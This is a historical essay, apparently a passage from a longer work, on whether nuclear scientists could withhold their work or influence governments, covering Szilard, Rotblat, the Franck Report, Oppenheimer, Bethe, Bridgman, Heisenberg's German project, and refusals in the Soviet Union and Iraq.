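Soviet physicists had followed the open literature closely. In February 1941, Maslov urged the Soviet defence minister to pursue the military use of fission (*About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, 1941). He cited recent research, most of it published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. But the experts the military consulted were cautious. After reviewing proposals by Maslov and his colleagues, the Radium Institute (1941) replied in April that the practical use of nuclear energy was "a more or less distant prospect".

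In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, notes that this important paper drew no public response. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgii Flerov was born in 1913"), he saw that articles on nuclear topics had vanished and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

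It was a good inference. One physicist may stop publishing because he is ill or his experiment has failed, but when everyone in a field stops soon after its most exciting discovery, there is probably a common cause. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a blog post by a computer security researcher, says that the embargo hid the details but revealed "the high-order bit", or most important piece of information, which was that the Americans and British thought fission worth pursuing during a war.

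The embargo was public. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

The blog post suggests that the missing papers were arguably the crucial factor in Stalin's decision to go ahead. Other accounts give more weight to spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. Even in Scientific Russia's version, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front only in 1943, once intelligence had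 confirmed that the West was working on a bomb. His letter probably helped the case for a Soviet programme, but Stalin had better evidence from intelligence reports.

The embargo on publication alerted the Soviet Union to the American programme, but continued publication would have done so too. Flerov would have found articles on graphite and plutonium in the journals, and would have learned how to make a bomb as well as that others were trying to make one. Soviet physicists, like the Germans, did not at first take graphite seriously as a moderator, so the embargo may have slowed their technical work.

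### How the government took over

In June 1940, while Breit was still writing to editors, Roosevelt placed the uranium research under a new National Defense Research Committee. By November 1941 officials had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000. Smyth reports that Breit's system was still nominally operating in June 1945, but had almost nothing left to review because most American physicists had gone into war work. The voluntary embargo was much easier to maintain once they had stopped writing papers for journals.

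The physicists withheld their results from Germany and, less successfully, from the Soviet Union, but they never tried to keep the bomb from the United States. Szilard helped bring it to Roosevelt's attention in 1939, then complained that officials were moving too slowly. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt restricted discussion of general policy on uranium to himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The group included none of the physicists who had started the embargo.

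## Did the scientists who built the bomb have leverage over their own government?

The physicists who had kept their results from Germany spent the rest of the war building a bomb for the United States, which could not have built one without them. They had very little say in how the government used it. One man tried to bargain with his patents and another quit the project, but neither changed the government's plans. Many more gave advice or signed petitions, which officials could ignore. Their main success came after the war, when they lobbied Congress over who should control atomic energy, but the law they helped pass left them with even less to withhold.

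Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, was probably the scientist with the most influence. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said that only Bush had both the power and the will to turn a small research effort into a programme to produce bombs. Bush got his influence by promising the government a weapon and running the office that would help deliver it.

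### Szilard's patents

Unlike most of his colleagues, Szilard could claim some of the reactor inventions as his own and bargain with them. He and Fermi had worked out much of the design of a graphite reactor at Columbia before November 1940, when Szilard began working under a government contract.

Officials worried that scientists who owned patents might use them to control what others did with their inventions, according to a radio report carried by the public broadcaster WVIA (2008). In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered his officials to control as much of the project as possible through patents. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that built the bomb, describes how they did so. Many early contracts let a university or company patent its inventions and keep the title, as long as the government could use the inventions for defence. Officials renegotiated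 these contracts so that a government officer decided who got the rights, and they backdated the change to the start of each contract.

Individual scientists had to sign as well. The law professor Picker (2014) quotes the war secretary, Henry Stimson, as saying that everyone engaged in the work had to assign all rights in their inventions to their government. By the end of 1946 the army's patent lawyers had registered 5,600 inventions. They made exceptions to the standard terms for a few contractors, including General Electric and the chemical company du Pont.

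The government used patents to try to control the atomic bomb, although no enemy would have respected them. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein accepts that patents now look inadequate for this purpose, but points out that the bomb was then new and almost unregulated. The government wanted to own the whole field when the war ended, and a physicist with a strong patent claim to the reactor was an obstacle to that.

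General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the project in September 1942, distrusted Szilard from the start. That October he drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. OSTI reports that he held it back only because Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked, sent a hasty telegram. Szilard had been complaining about compartmentalisation, the army's rule that scientists could discuss only what they needed for their own tasks. Groves wanted the rule for security, but it also made organising harder for scientists.

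Szilard did not want to sign over his patents and gave way only when Groves threatened him. A contract dated 1 December 1943, which the United States Engineer Office (1944) sent him two months later, transferred a patent application to the government for $15,417.60, about sixteen months' pay at the $950 a month in his employment contract. That contract also required him to hand over any future inventions and allowed the laboratory to dismiss him immediately for "conduct inimical to the interests of the United States Government". A memo of 8 December in his University of Chicago papers shows that he was still waiting for his salary from 1 January. Whether or not Groves had anything to do with the delay, eleven months without pay probably made it harder for Szilard to hold out for better terms.

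Szilard's aims are uncertain. WVIA mentions only money, but some historians think he also hoped to win scientists a say in how the army ran the project. He seems to have asked for more money in the 1950s. In a letter preserved in his correspondence, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army, replied that he had negotiated at length with his own lawyer's advice and that the matter was closed.

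The patents would have given Szilard little leverage even without the threats. Since 1910, American law had let the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission and left the owner to sue for compensation. Szilard could not have stopped the government from building a reactor, and by December 1943 it had been operating one for a year. At most he might have made it pay for his invention, so K in the bargaining model was roughly the cost of a lawsuit.

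In February 1944 Szilard drafted notes for a conversation with Bush, with headings such as "Rule by Directives" and "The Exclusion Principle". He apparently still wanted scientists to have more say, but he no longer had any patents to offer in return. The government published his and Fermi's reactor patent in May 1955. The Atomic Energy Commission sent him a copy for his files and thanked him for reporting the invention.

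### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, withheld his labour. He had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

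The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, and the security chief admitted that the file was worthless. Rotblat still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964.

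Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the work. According to the museum's account of his career, he studied gamma radiation and then joined the group using the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Others could do both jobs, and Los Alamos tested a bomb less than seven months after he left. A larger walkout might have mattered, because the laboratory was still struggling with the plutonium bomb, which needed a precisely shaped explosion to squeeze the metal from all sides at once. The ban on giving his reasons made Rotblat less likely to start one.

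A strike might not have happened anyway. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Among those who did have scruples, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some believed that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Only those who feared for their careers wanted to stop but felt unable to, so only they might have joined a strike if enough others had gone first.

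### The Franck Report and the reply

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on reactors, and its scientists had time to think about what would happen next. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton told his staff about the committee's findings the next day. Seven of them, led by the German-born chemist and physicist James Franck, finished a written reply on 11 June.

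Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and other countries might build their own bombs within a few years. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, which required trust. A surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy that trust and start an arms race. They recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it against Japan if Japan refused to surrender and other nations and the American public approved.

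Franck and colleagues had a separate argument for readers who doubted that any agreement was possible. If an arms race was coming, the United States should delay its start for as long as it could, because it was about to learn how to make much larger amounts of explosive material. Even a demonstration might then be a mistake, since it would show other countries that the bomb worked. This is an argument for the government to keep the bomb hidden. They said nothing about withholding their own work from the government, and they stressed that they did not claim to speak with authority on national policy.

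The army disliked even this. A censor blotted out a sentence and softened others. The scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and he changed the wording so that it no longer seemed to be about who should decide.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. It then went to the Interim Committee's scientific panel, whose members were Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. On the wider questions, they wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" and "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. The first claim was literally true, because the government had made everyone sign over their inventions. On 21 June the Interim Committee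 confirmed its decision, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

Physicists' lack of special competence is a good reason for officials not to defer to them on how Japan would react to a demonstration. But the panel still gave its own opinion on much the same question, and officials found it useful because it agreed with theirs. Franck's group knew at least as much physics as the panel, but its members were less well placed and could offer the committee only an argument it had already rejected.

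### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to reach Truman directly. In the final version of his petition, dated 17 July 1945, he asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed, including Szilard. Other scientists circulated their own petitions at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium.

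At Los Alamos, where scientists were finishing the bomb, hardly anyone saw Szilard's petition. Szilard had sent a copy to Teller, who asked Oppenheimer for advice and then decided not to circulate it. In a later interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Teller said that Oppenheimer had told him scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having let Oppenheimer talk him out of circulating it. But in his letter to Szilard at the time, Teller gave a reason of his own, writing that having worked out the weapon by accident did not entitle scientists to a voice in its use. Teller gave the interview long after he and Oppenheimer had become enemies, so the letter is probably the better guide to what he thought in 1945.

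Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, on 24 July. The order to bomb Japan went out the next day. Groves kept the petition until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where officials filed it, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

The army also kept the public from seeing it. Szilard had cleared the text for release with the army in 1945, but after Hiroshima the army asked him to stamp it secret again. He refused, explaining that he had already given copies away and kept no list of who had them. The Atomic Energy Commission treated its own copy as secret until July 1957, though nothing in it was classified under the atomic energy law.

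### How much was left to withhold?

The scientists objected more as the bomb came closer to completion, and by then it needed less of their work.

| Date | What scientists did | State of the bomb | What they could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1943 | Szilard signed over his early inventions | One reactor had run for a year; Los Alamos had been open for about eight months | Most of the design work |
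| December 1944 | Rotblat left | The plutonium bomb was unproven | Much of the work on the plutonium bomb |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck's group reported | The first test was five weeks away | Testing and final assembly |
| 17 July 1945 | Szilard dated his petition | Los Alamos had tested a plutonium bomb the day before | Assembly, and work on later bombs |

Until 1945, most of the scientists wanted the bomb in case Germany got one, so a threat to stop work would not have been believable. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists had about ten weeks before the first test in which they could have threatened to stop without helping it.

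By then, the people who most wanted restraint were in Chicago, where a strike would have done little to delay a bomb that Los Alamos was finishing. At Los Alamos, many of the technical staff were enlisted soldiers, who could not resign. Even the Chicago scientists disagreed about what they wanted. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 26 per cent favoured a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Another 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest. Only 13 per cent chose one of the two options that ruled out using it in the war. A threat to withhold labour needs a demand that most of the strikers share, and the majority who favoured trying a demonstration first would probably have split over whether to stop work.

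### What the scientists won in 1946

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. In October 1945 the administration's allies in Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Its supporters tried to rush it through the House after a single day of hearings.

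Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, sent members to Washington and explained the physics to senators and journalists. At first they had no help from their leaders, because Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had all endorsed the bill. But they found allies among officials who did not want the army in charge and senators who wanted a bill of their own. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. It put five full-time civilians in charge and gave the military a liaison committee instead of seats on the commission.

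Scientists withheld little to get this result. Many were returning to universities that autumn, and officials who needed to keep the laboratories staffed may have been more willing to listen. But most would have left whatever Congress did, so the government could not have kept them by dropping the bill. Lobbying succeeded mainly because Congress was divided and the question was public. Advice had failed in June 1945, when a handful of officials decided in secret and a scientist who disagreed with them had nobody else to persuade.

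The scientists had also asked for a much smaller concession than giving up the bomb. They wanted civilians to run the programme, which Truman could grant while the arsenal kept growing.

The same law gave the new commission ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also made information about atomic weapons and the production of their fuel secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, whether or not that person worked for the government. A scientist who disclosed such information to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Congress had tightened the secrecy rules in response to news in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

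Congress also abolished private patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or their fuel, though owners of existing patents could claim compensation. Before the war, Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome had patented a process for slowing neutrons that most of the atomic industry came to use. *Slow Neutrons* describes their dispute with the government over royalties. Like Szilard, they could ask for payment but had no say in how the government used their invention.

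Under this law, a physicist could no longer decide for himself who should know about his results, as Szilard had in 1939, and no one could privately own a reactor that made material for bombs. Scientists could still refuse to work or advise the government through the General Advisory Committee, which the Act created. The next big decision tested whether either option gave them leverage.

### The hydrogen bomb

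In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Teller, Lawrence and others responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The commission asked its advisory committee for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Fermi, Rabi and Conant.

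On 30 October all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought the United States should never build it, because its only real use would be to kill civilians on an enormous scale. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. The commissioners backed the committee by three votes to two. The military chiefs disagreed, as did Senator McMahon, whose law had created the committee. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

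No earlier advisers to an American president on atomic weapons had been in a better position than these, who had official standing, full access to secrets and most of the commission on their side. They lost because Truman thought the Soviet Union would build the weapon anyway, and because other experts told him it was feasible and necessary. Their advice probably delayed the decision by three months.

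Scientists also had much more to withhold than in July 1945, because nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Teller's design did not work. He badly wanted help from Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war and was one of the few people who might be able to fix it. Bethe refused in the autumn of 1949 after talking to Weisskopf, the physicist who had sent Szilard's proposal to Paris ten years earlier. In February 1950, Bethe and eleven other physicists called on the United States to promise never to use the weapon first.

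Bethe changed his mind after the Korean War began that June. He later said he had gone back to Los Alamos hoping to prove the bomb was impossible. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe concluded that the Soviets could find it too, and helped build the bomb. The United States tested the first one in November 1952.

Bethe's refusal lasted less than a year and probably did the programme little harm. The programme lacked an idea, and Ulam and Teller found it without him. The episode also shows why a refusal based on consequences is hard to keep up. Bethe did not want the weapon to exist. Once he thought it would exist anyway, staying away no longer served that purpose and might have left the Soviet Union as the only country that had it.

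### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer never withheld his labour from the government, and after Truman's decision he stayed on as an adviser. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Nichols, by then the commission's general manager, set out the charges in a letter. They mostly concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives and a lie he had told security officers during the war, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols claimed that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the project after Truman approved it, and that this had discouraged other scientists from joining.

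The board that heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954 found that he was loyal and had kept secrets well, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. It thought that he had dampened enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb project and that he and others had delayed it, though it did not find that he had urged anyone to stay away. If that is right, his reluctance did more to withhold the bomb than anything Bethe did openly. But the board relied partly on Teller and other supporters of the bomb, who had reason to blame Oppenheimer for the slow start. Teller's own design had failed, and more recruits might not have rescued it.

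On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. They based it on Oppenheimer's associations and what they called defects of character, and said that his advice on the hydrogen bomb was not a reason. Smyth, who had written the official account of the atomic project, dissented. Because the commission could have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract expire the next day, many scientists took the decision as a warning, whatever the commissioners intended.

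The government can easily dismiss advisers on secret weapons because their influence depends on access it grants. When Oppenheimer lost his clearance, the government lost only his advice, which it had already rejected on the question that mattered most. Other scientists protested but kept working.

*Containing science*, a dissertation on the Cold War, finds that officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds and countered technical objections by promoting experts who disagreed. It concludes that the government consistently defeated scientists' dissent. That seems too strong for every case, since scientists' warnings about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, and the scientists who worked for it did so mostly by persuading voters and presidents.

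In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, on the grounds that the commission had broken its own rules.

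## Can scientists withhold their work from a dictatorship?

Scientists abroad can refuse to help a dictatorship at almost no risk, but they can withhold only what its own scientists don't already know. Scientists inside the country have far more to withhold, but the government can imprison or torture them for refusing. There is little evidence for the best-known story of a successful refusal, that German physicists kept the atomic bomb from Hitler. Germany did lose many of its physicists, but mostly because the Nazis drove them out.

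### Bridgman's boycott

In February 1939 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman announced in *Science* that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. He handed a copy of the statement to any such citizen who visited. Kemble and Birch (1970) reprint it in *Percy Williams Bridgman*.

Bridgman argued that a citizen of a totalitarian state was no longer free, because the state could compel him to do anything that served its purposes. Explaining an experiment to such a person therefore risked letting his government use it, whatever he thought of that government. Bridgman wanted to make it harder for these states to misuse scientific information. He also wanted to give the individual a chance "to express his abhorrence of their practices", even if doing so had no effect. He was not bargaining with the dictators, because he asked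 them for nothing.

Percy Bridgman knew he was breaking with a tradition he admired. The Harvard Crimson's *Percy Bridgman Bans Fascists in Fiery Manifesto* quotes him as calling science probably the only human activity "which knows no nationalisms". He thought the totalitarian states had already ended that tradition by commandeering their scientists.

Bridgman had knowledge worth withholding, because he studied matter under very high pressure and had no real competitor in the field. His work also had military uses, and his techniques had led to a way of strengthening gun barrels by stretching them from the inside. But his published papers described his methods in detail, down to how to drill a narrow hole through 17 inches of steel, and his statement did not mention publication. A German physicist with access to a good library would have missed mainly what could be learned only by watching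 Bridgman work.

Some of Bridgman's colleagues disagreed with where he drew the line. Pitirim Sorokin, a Harvard sociologist whom the Soviet government had expelled in 1922, thought scientists should keep any discovery with a use in war secret from every government but their own, because friendly countries might become enemies. He would still gladly have taught Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini some common sense in his own classes, according to The Minneapolis Tribune's *Sorokin Would Welcome Fuehrer, Duce at Harvard* (1939). He had a point about friendly countries, since the Soviet Union became an American ally in 1941 and a rival soon after the war. But his rule would not protect scientists from their own government.

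Bridgman's ban also applied to people who hated the governments he was trying to hurt. JTA's *Manifesto by 1,284 Noted U.S. Scientists Denounces Racialism, Fascist Position on Science* reports that the anthropologist Franz Boas, who led an earlier protest, was sure that most German scientists abhorred fascism. Bridgman could have replied that their opinions made no difference if the state could compel them. That is a good reply when the visitor was going home, but a poor one when he was trying to leave Germany and needed friends at Harvard.

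Bridgman was willing to work for his own government. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, finds that he asked for more demanding war work in 1942. From late 1943 he measured how uranium, and later plutonium, behaved under pressure, which helped design the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Jalloh sees no contradiction, because Bridgman thought scientists could work for a government as long as they did so voluntarily. But in his last book, published in 1959, Bridgman favoured compulsory service for everyone in wartime. He seems to have objected less to compulsion than to what the dictators used it for.

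### Could twelve physicists have prevented the bomb?

Robert Jungk (1956), in *Heller als tausend Sonnen* ("Brighter than a Thousand Suns"), told the history of the bomb as a story about people who could still have prevented it in the summer of 1939 but missed their chance. Jungk, a journalist and German Jew who had fled the Nazis, interviewed many of the physicists. According to Jungk, Heisenberg said that twelve people could have prevented the bomb if they had all agreed.

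Heisenberg's own letters make it hard to believe that he joined a pact to prevent the bomb. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk* (1956), he recalls that in the summer of 1939 he did not seriously consider that anyone might use atomic weapons in the coming war. He wondered whether he had repressed the thought out of fear.

By that summer it was also too late in Germany. Joos, Harteck and Groth had already written to the authorities in April, and no agreement among famous physicists could have undone that. About a hundred scientists eventually joined the German project, according to The New York Review of Books, so the government would not have had to rely on the twelve. Joliot had just refused a much smaller request from colleagues he had no reason to fear, who had asked him to delay publishing some papers.

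Heisenberg said he did suggest a pact when he visited Niels Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen in 1941. He told Jungk in January 1957 that he had asked Bohr whether physicists everywhere might agree not to attempt atomic bombs, since these would take such an enormous effort anyway. He feared for his life because he thought German agents were watching Bohr, so he spoke in hints. By his account, Bohr was shocked and apparently took him to mean that Germany was making great progress. Bohr also thought it hopeless to influence what physicists did in other countries during a war.

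Bohr had good reason to be wary, whatever Heisenberg intended. The United States was much better placed to build a bomb, so a promise by both sides to stop would have favored Germany. Heisenberg conceded this in the letter, writing that, if one wanted to exaggerate, the proposal was indirectly one "in favor of Hitler". Bohr also had no way to check that German physicists had stopped. Heisenberg did not dare speak openly even to him, an old friend, and so could not offer much of a guarantee about what German laboratories would do.

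Bohr remembered the meeting differently. After reading part of Heisenberg's account in the Danish edition of Jungk's book, he drafted several replies but sent none. His family released the drafts in 2002. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that people still dispute what Bohr was trying to say, but that he clearly and vehemently disagreed with Heisenberg. Both men were writing about fifteen years after the event, and Heisenberg warned that his memory might deceive him. Their conversation is therefore weak evidence of a serious attempt at a pact.

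### Did German physicists hold back?

Jungk also made a stronger claim, that German physicists had actively kept the bomb from Hitler. Heisenberg had suggested something like this in a 1946 article, writing that the physicists had tried from the start to control the project and had steered it away from weapons.

In his 1957 letter he explained how they could have done so. Physicists could not have prevented a bomb that was easy to build, and there would have been nothing to prevent if it had been impossible. But it was possible and extremely difficult, so they could honestly tell officials either that it would probably come too late for the war or that a huge effort might just produce it in time. Officials who could not judge for themselves would have had to rely on whichever answer the physicists chose to stress. In this way, experts might deny a government a weapon without refusing to work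 on it.

The German army, however, could judge for itself, because its weapons office, Army Ordnance, had its own physicists, including Kurt Diebner. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, by the historian Mark Walker, describes a 150-page report to Army Ordnance, probably by Diebner and younger scientists on the project. They strongly recommended an industrial effort to build a reactor and produce material for bombs, but admitted that a bomb itself was a rather distant prospect. The army decided against this effort because the war was going badly and other projects needed the same scarce resources. Heisenberg later implied that the decision came out of a June 1942 meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in which Heisenberg had played a large part. Walker finds that the army had decided more than half a year earlier.

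The report to Army Ordnance requested more resources, which the army refused. This is strong evidence that the project's scientists as a group were not holding back. Walker also thinks it implausible that they were, because they had no reason to obstruct something they knew nobody could finish before the war ended. This argument is less convincing, because officials presumably got their estimate of how long a bomb would take from scientists, who could have obstructed the project by exaggerating it. But Walker finds no documents to support that either.

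Writers have drawn opposite conclusions about Heisenberg from the Farm Hall transcripts, which many people had hoped would settle the matter. The British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, for six months from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts came out in 1992. A year later Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War*, portrayed Heisenberg as having single-handedly denied Hitler the bomb. In 1998 the historian Paul Lawrence Rose used the same transcripts to argue that Heisenberg was morally equivalent to the worst of the Nazis.

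Both could find passages to quote. After the news of Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Erich Bagge called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted success, and added that this might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Karl Wirtz thought everything would have been all right if they had started properly in 1939.

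The transcripts are also incomplete. The British wrote out only the parts they considered important, mostly technical discussions, and reused the recording discs. Apart from a few passages in German, only an English translation survives. Physics Today concludes that both Powers and Rose read their existing views into the transcripts.

The timing of the conversations is a bigger problem, because the prisoners had just learned that the Americans had succeeded where they had not, and they knew they would have to explain themselves. On 8 August they agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not looked feasible with Germany's resources. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had never worked on the project, later called their story the *Lesart*, or "version". According to its fuller form, the scientists had only ever wanted a peaceful reactor. Jungk, who had gone further and presented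 the Germans as morally superior to their American colleagues, eventually called his own book an example of wishful thinking.

Letters and diaries are more useful when the writer had no audience to persuade. Gottstein cites a personal letter that Heisenberg wrote in October 1941, within weeks of his visit to Bohr. In it, Heisenberg called the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction a fantasy, except perhaps in the distant future. Someone who believed this had little reason to organise resistance to a bomb. Gottstein concludes that the project ended because a bomb looked too slow and expensive to help win the war, and that moral scruples, sabotage and incompetence played no part.

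Bagge's diary is the best evidence that some German physicists did withhold their labour, or at least their effort. In August 1945 he complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235. He and Diebner edited the entries from those days before publishing the diary, to give the impression that nobody had seriously thought of building a bomb. Bagge did not say that the physicists had moral reasons, and even if he was right about them, they may simply have preferred other research.

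Heisenberg claimed less for himself than Powers later claimed for him. He asked Jungk in 1956 not to take him for a member of the resistance, and wrote that he had always felt ashamed before the men who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944. Some German physicists were probably relieved that nobody ordered them to build a bomb, but the evidence does not show that any of them prevented one.

### Open refusals in the Soviet Union and Iraq

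Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the most famous Soviet physicists, did withdraw openly. In 1945 Stalin appointed him to the committee that ran the atomic project under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. Within months Kapitsa wrote to Stalin asking to leave. He complained that Beria was directing scientists without understanding the science, and he thought the Soviet Union should look for its own cheaper route to a bomb instead of copying the American one. It took courage to write this about Beria, but Kapitsa is an awkward example of conscientious refusal because he objected to how Beria ran the project, not to the weapon.

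Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee overseeing the atomic project at the end of 1945. The following year the government dismissed him as director of his institute, and he spent the rest of Stalin's rule doing experiments at his country house. The institute worked on the atomic project under a new director. In August 1949, less than four years after Kapitsa withdrew, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Soviet spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which made any single physicist easier to do without.

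In Iraq the punishment was far worse. Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior scientist at the country's atomic energy commission, refused to work on a bomb for Saddam Hussein. The regime arrested him in 1979, tortured him and kept him in prison until he escaped during the Gulf War in 1991. His colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Britain, protested against the arrest, and the regime detained him too. After his release in 1981 Jafar went back to work and led the effort to enrich uranium for a bomb.

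Al-Shahristani showed that a brave enough person can refuse even under torture. But the regime did not need to break him, because it got the work it wanted from Jafar. Fear may not have been Jafar's only motive, since Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor that June, angering even many Iraqis who disliked Saddam.

Iraq had still not built a bomb when the Gulf War ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Al-Shahristani's complete refusal to work on the bomb may have slowed the programme, but his refusal alone did not deny Saddam the weapon, since the difficulty of enriching uranium also caused delays.

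### Why refusal costs most where it matters most

Scientists can refuse most safely where courts, elections and a free press already restrain the government. Bethe stayed out of work on the hydrogen bomb for months and returned when he chose to. Wiener published his refusal in a national magazine and kept his job at MIT. A dictatorship needs restraining much more, but it can compel scientists easily, so K in the bargaining model is low.

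TIME's *Science* (1938) divided German scientists since 1933 into those who had left, those who had stayed and kept quiet, and those who had joined in with Nazi ideas about science. It had no group for people who stayed and refused openly. For some of the work, the regime could also replace free workers with forced labourers, who, unlike the physicists, had no choice. The New York Review of Books reports that the Auer Company, which made most of the uranium plates for the German reactor experiments, used about two thousand women from the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

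Open refusal is also less likely to spread under a dictatorship. Heisenberg told Jungk that young people would see a professor who criticised the regime mildly as a harmless old man, while one who tried to organise students would be in a concentration camp within days, and nobody could talk about his death. Wiener could hope that other scientists would read his letter and follow him, whereas a German physicist could expect only that his colleagues would notice his absence and draw their own conclusions.

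Refusing is safest before a dictator has dismantled the courts and the press, but the danger is harder to see then. Scientists who wait until they are certain about a government may find that it is no longer safe to refuse. Heisenberg recalled that many Germans did not at first equate National Socialism with Hitler. He thought that in the early years people could loathe Hitler and still feel some understanding for the movement, as Weizsäcker had.

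Heisenberg argued that only people who appeared to go along with a dictatorship could resist it. A scientist might accept the job, then choose unpromising experiments, overestimate the difficulties or work slowly. This avoids an open confrontation, but it can amount to sabotage, and it is hard to coordinate. Scientists who hide their reluctance from the police must also hide it from most of their colleagues, so each may believe that everyone else is working hard. A rival who wants the credit can expose the delay by getting better results. A scientist who tells himself that he is going slowly may also still do useful work for the regime.

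Outsiders can rarely tell whether scientists are working slowly on purpose or simply failing, which is one reason people still argue about whether Heisenberg held back the German bomb project. After 1945, any German physicist could claim that he had deliberately stalled. Some may have, but Germany's failure to build a bomb is not enough evidence that they did.

### Leaving the country

Emigration takes a scientist's skills out of the government's reach and usually lets him go on working. In the autumn of 1939 the German authorities asked Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, to take German citizenship so that he could manage military research there. He declined and left for Cornell. The army still had his laboratory, and Diebner took over the institute.

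Debye had a foreign passport and a job to go to. Many others could not leave so easily, and a dictatorship can close its borders. Kapitsa had spent more than a decade at Cambridge when he visited the Soviet Union in 1934, and the government refused to let him go back. He therefore could not withhold his labour by emigrating in 1945.

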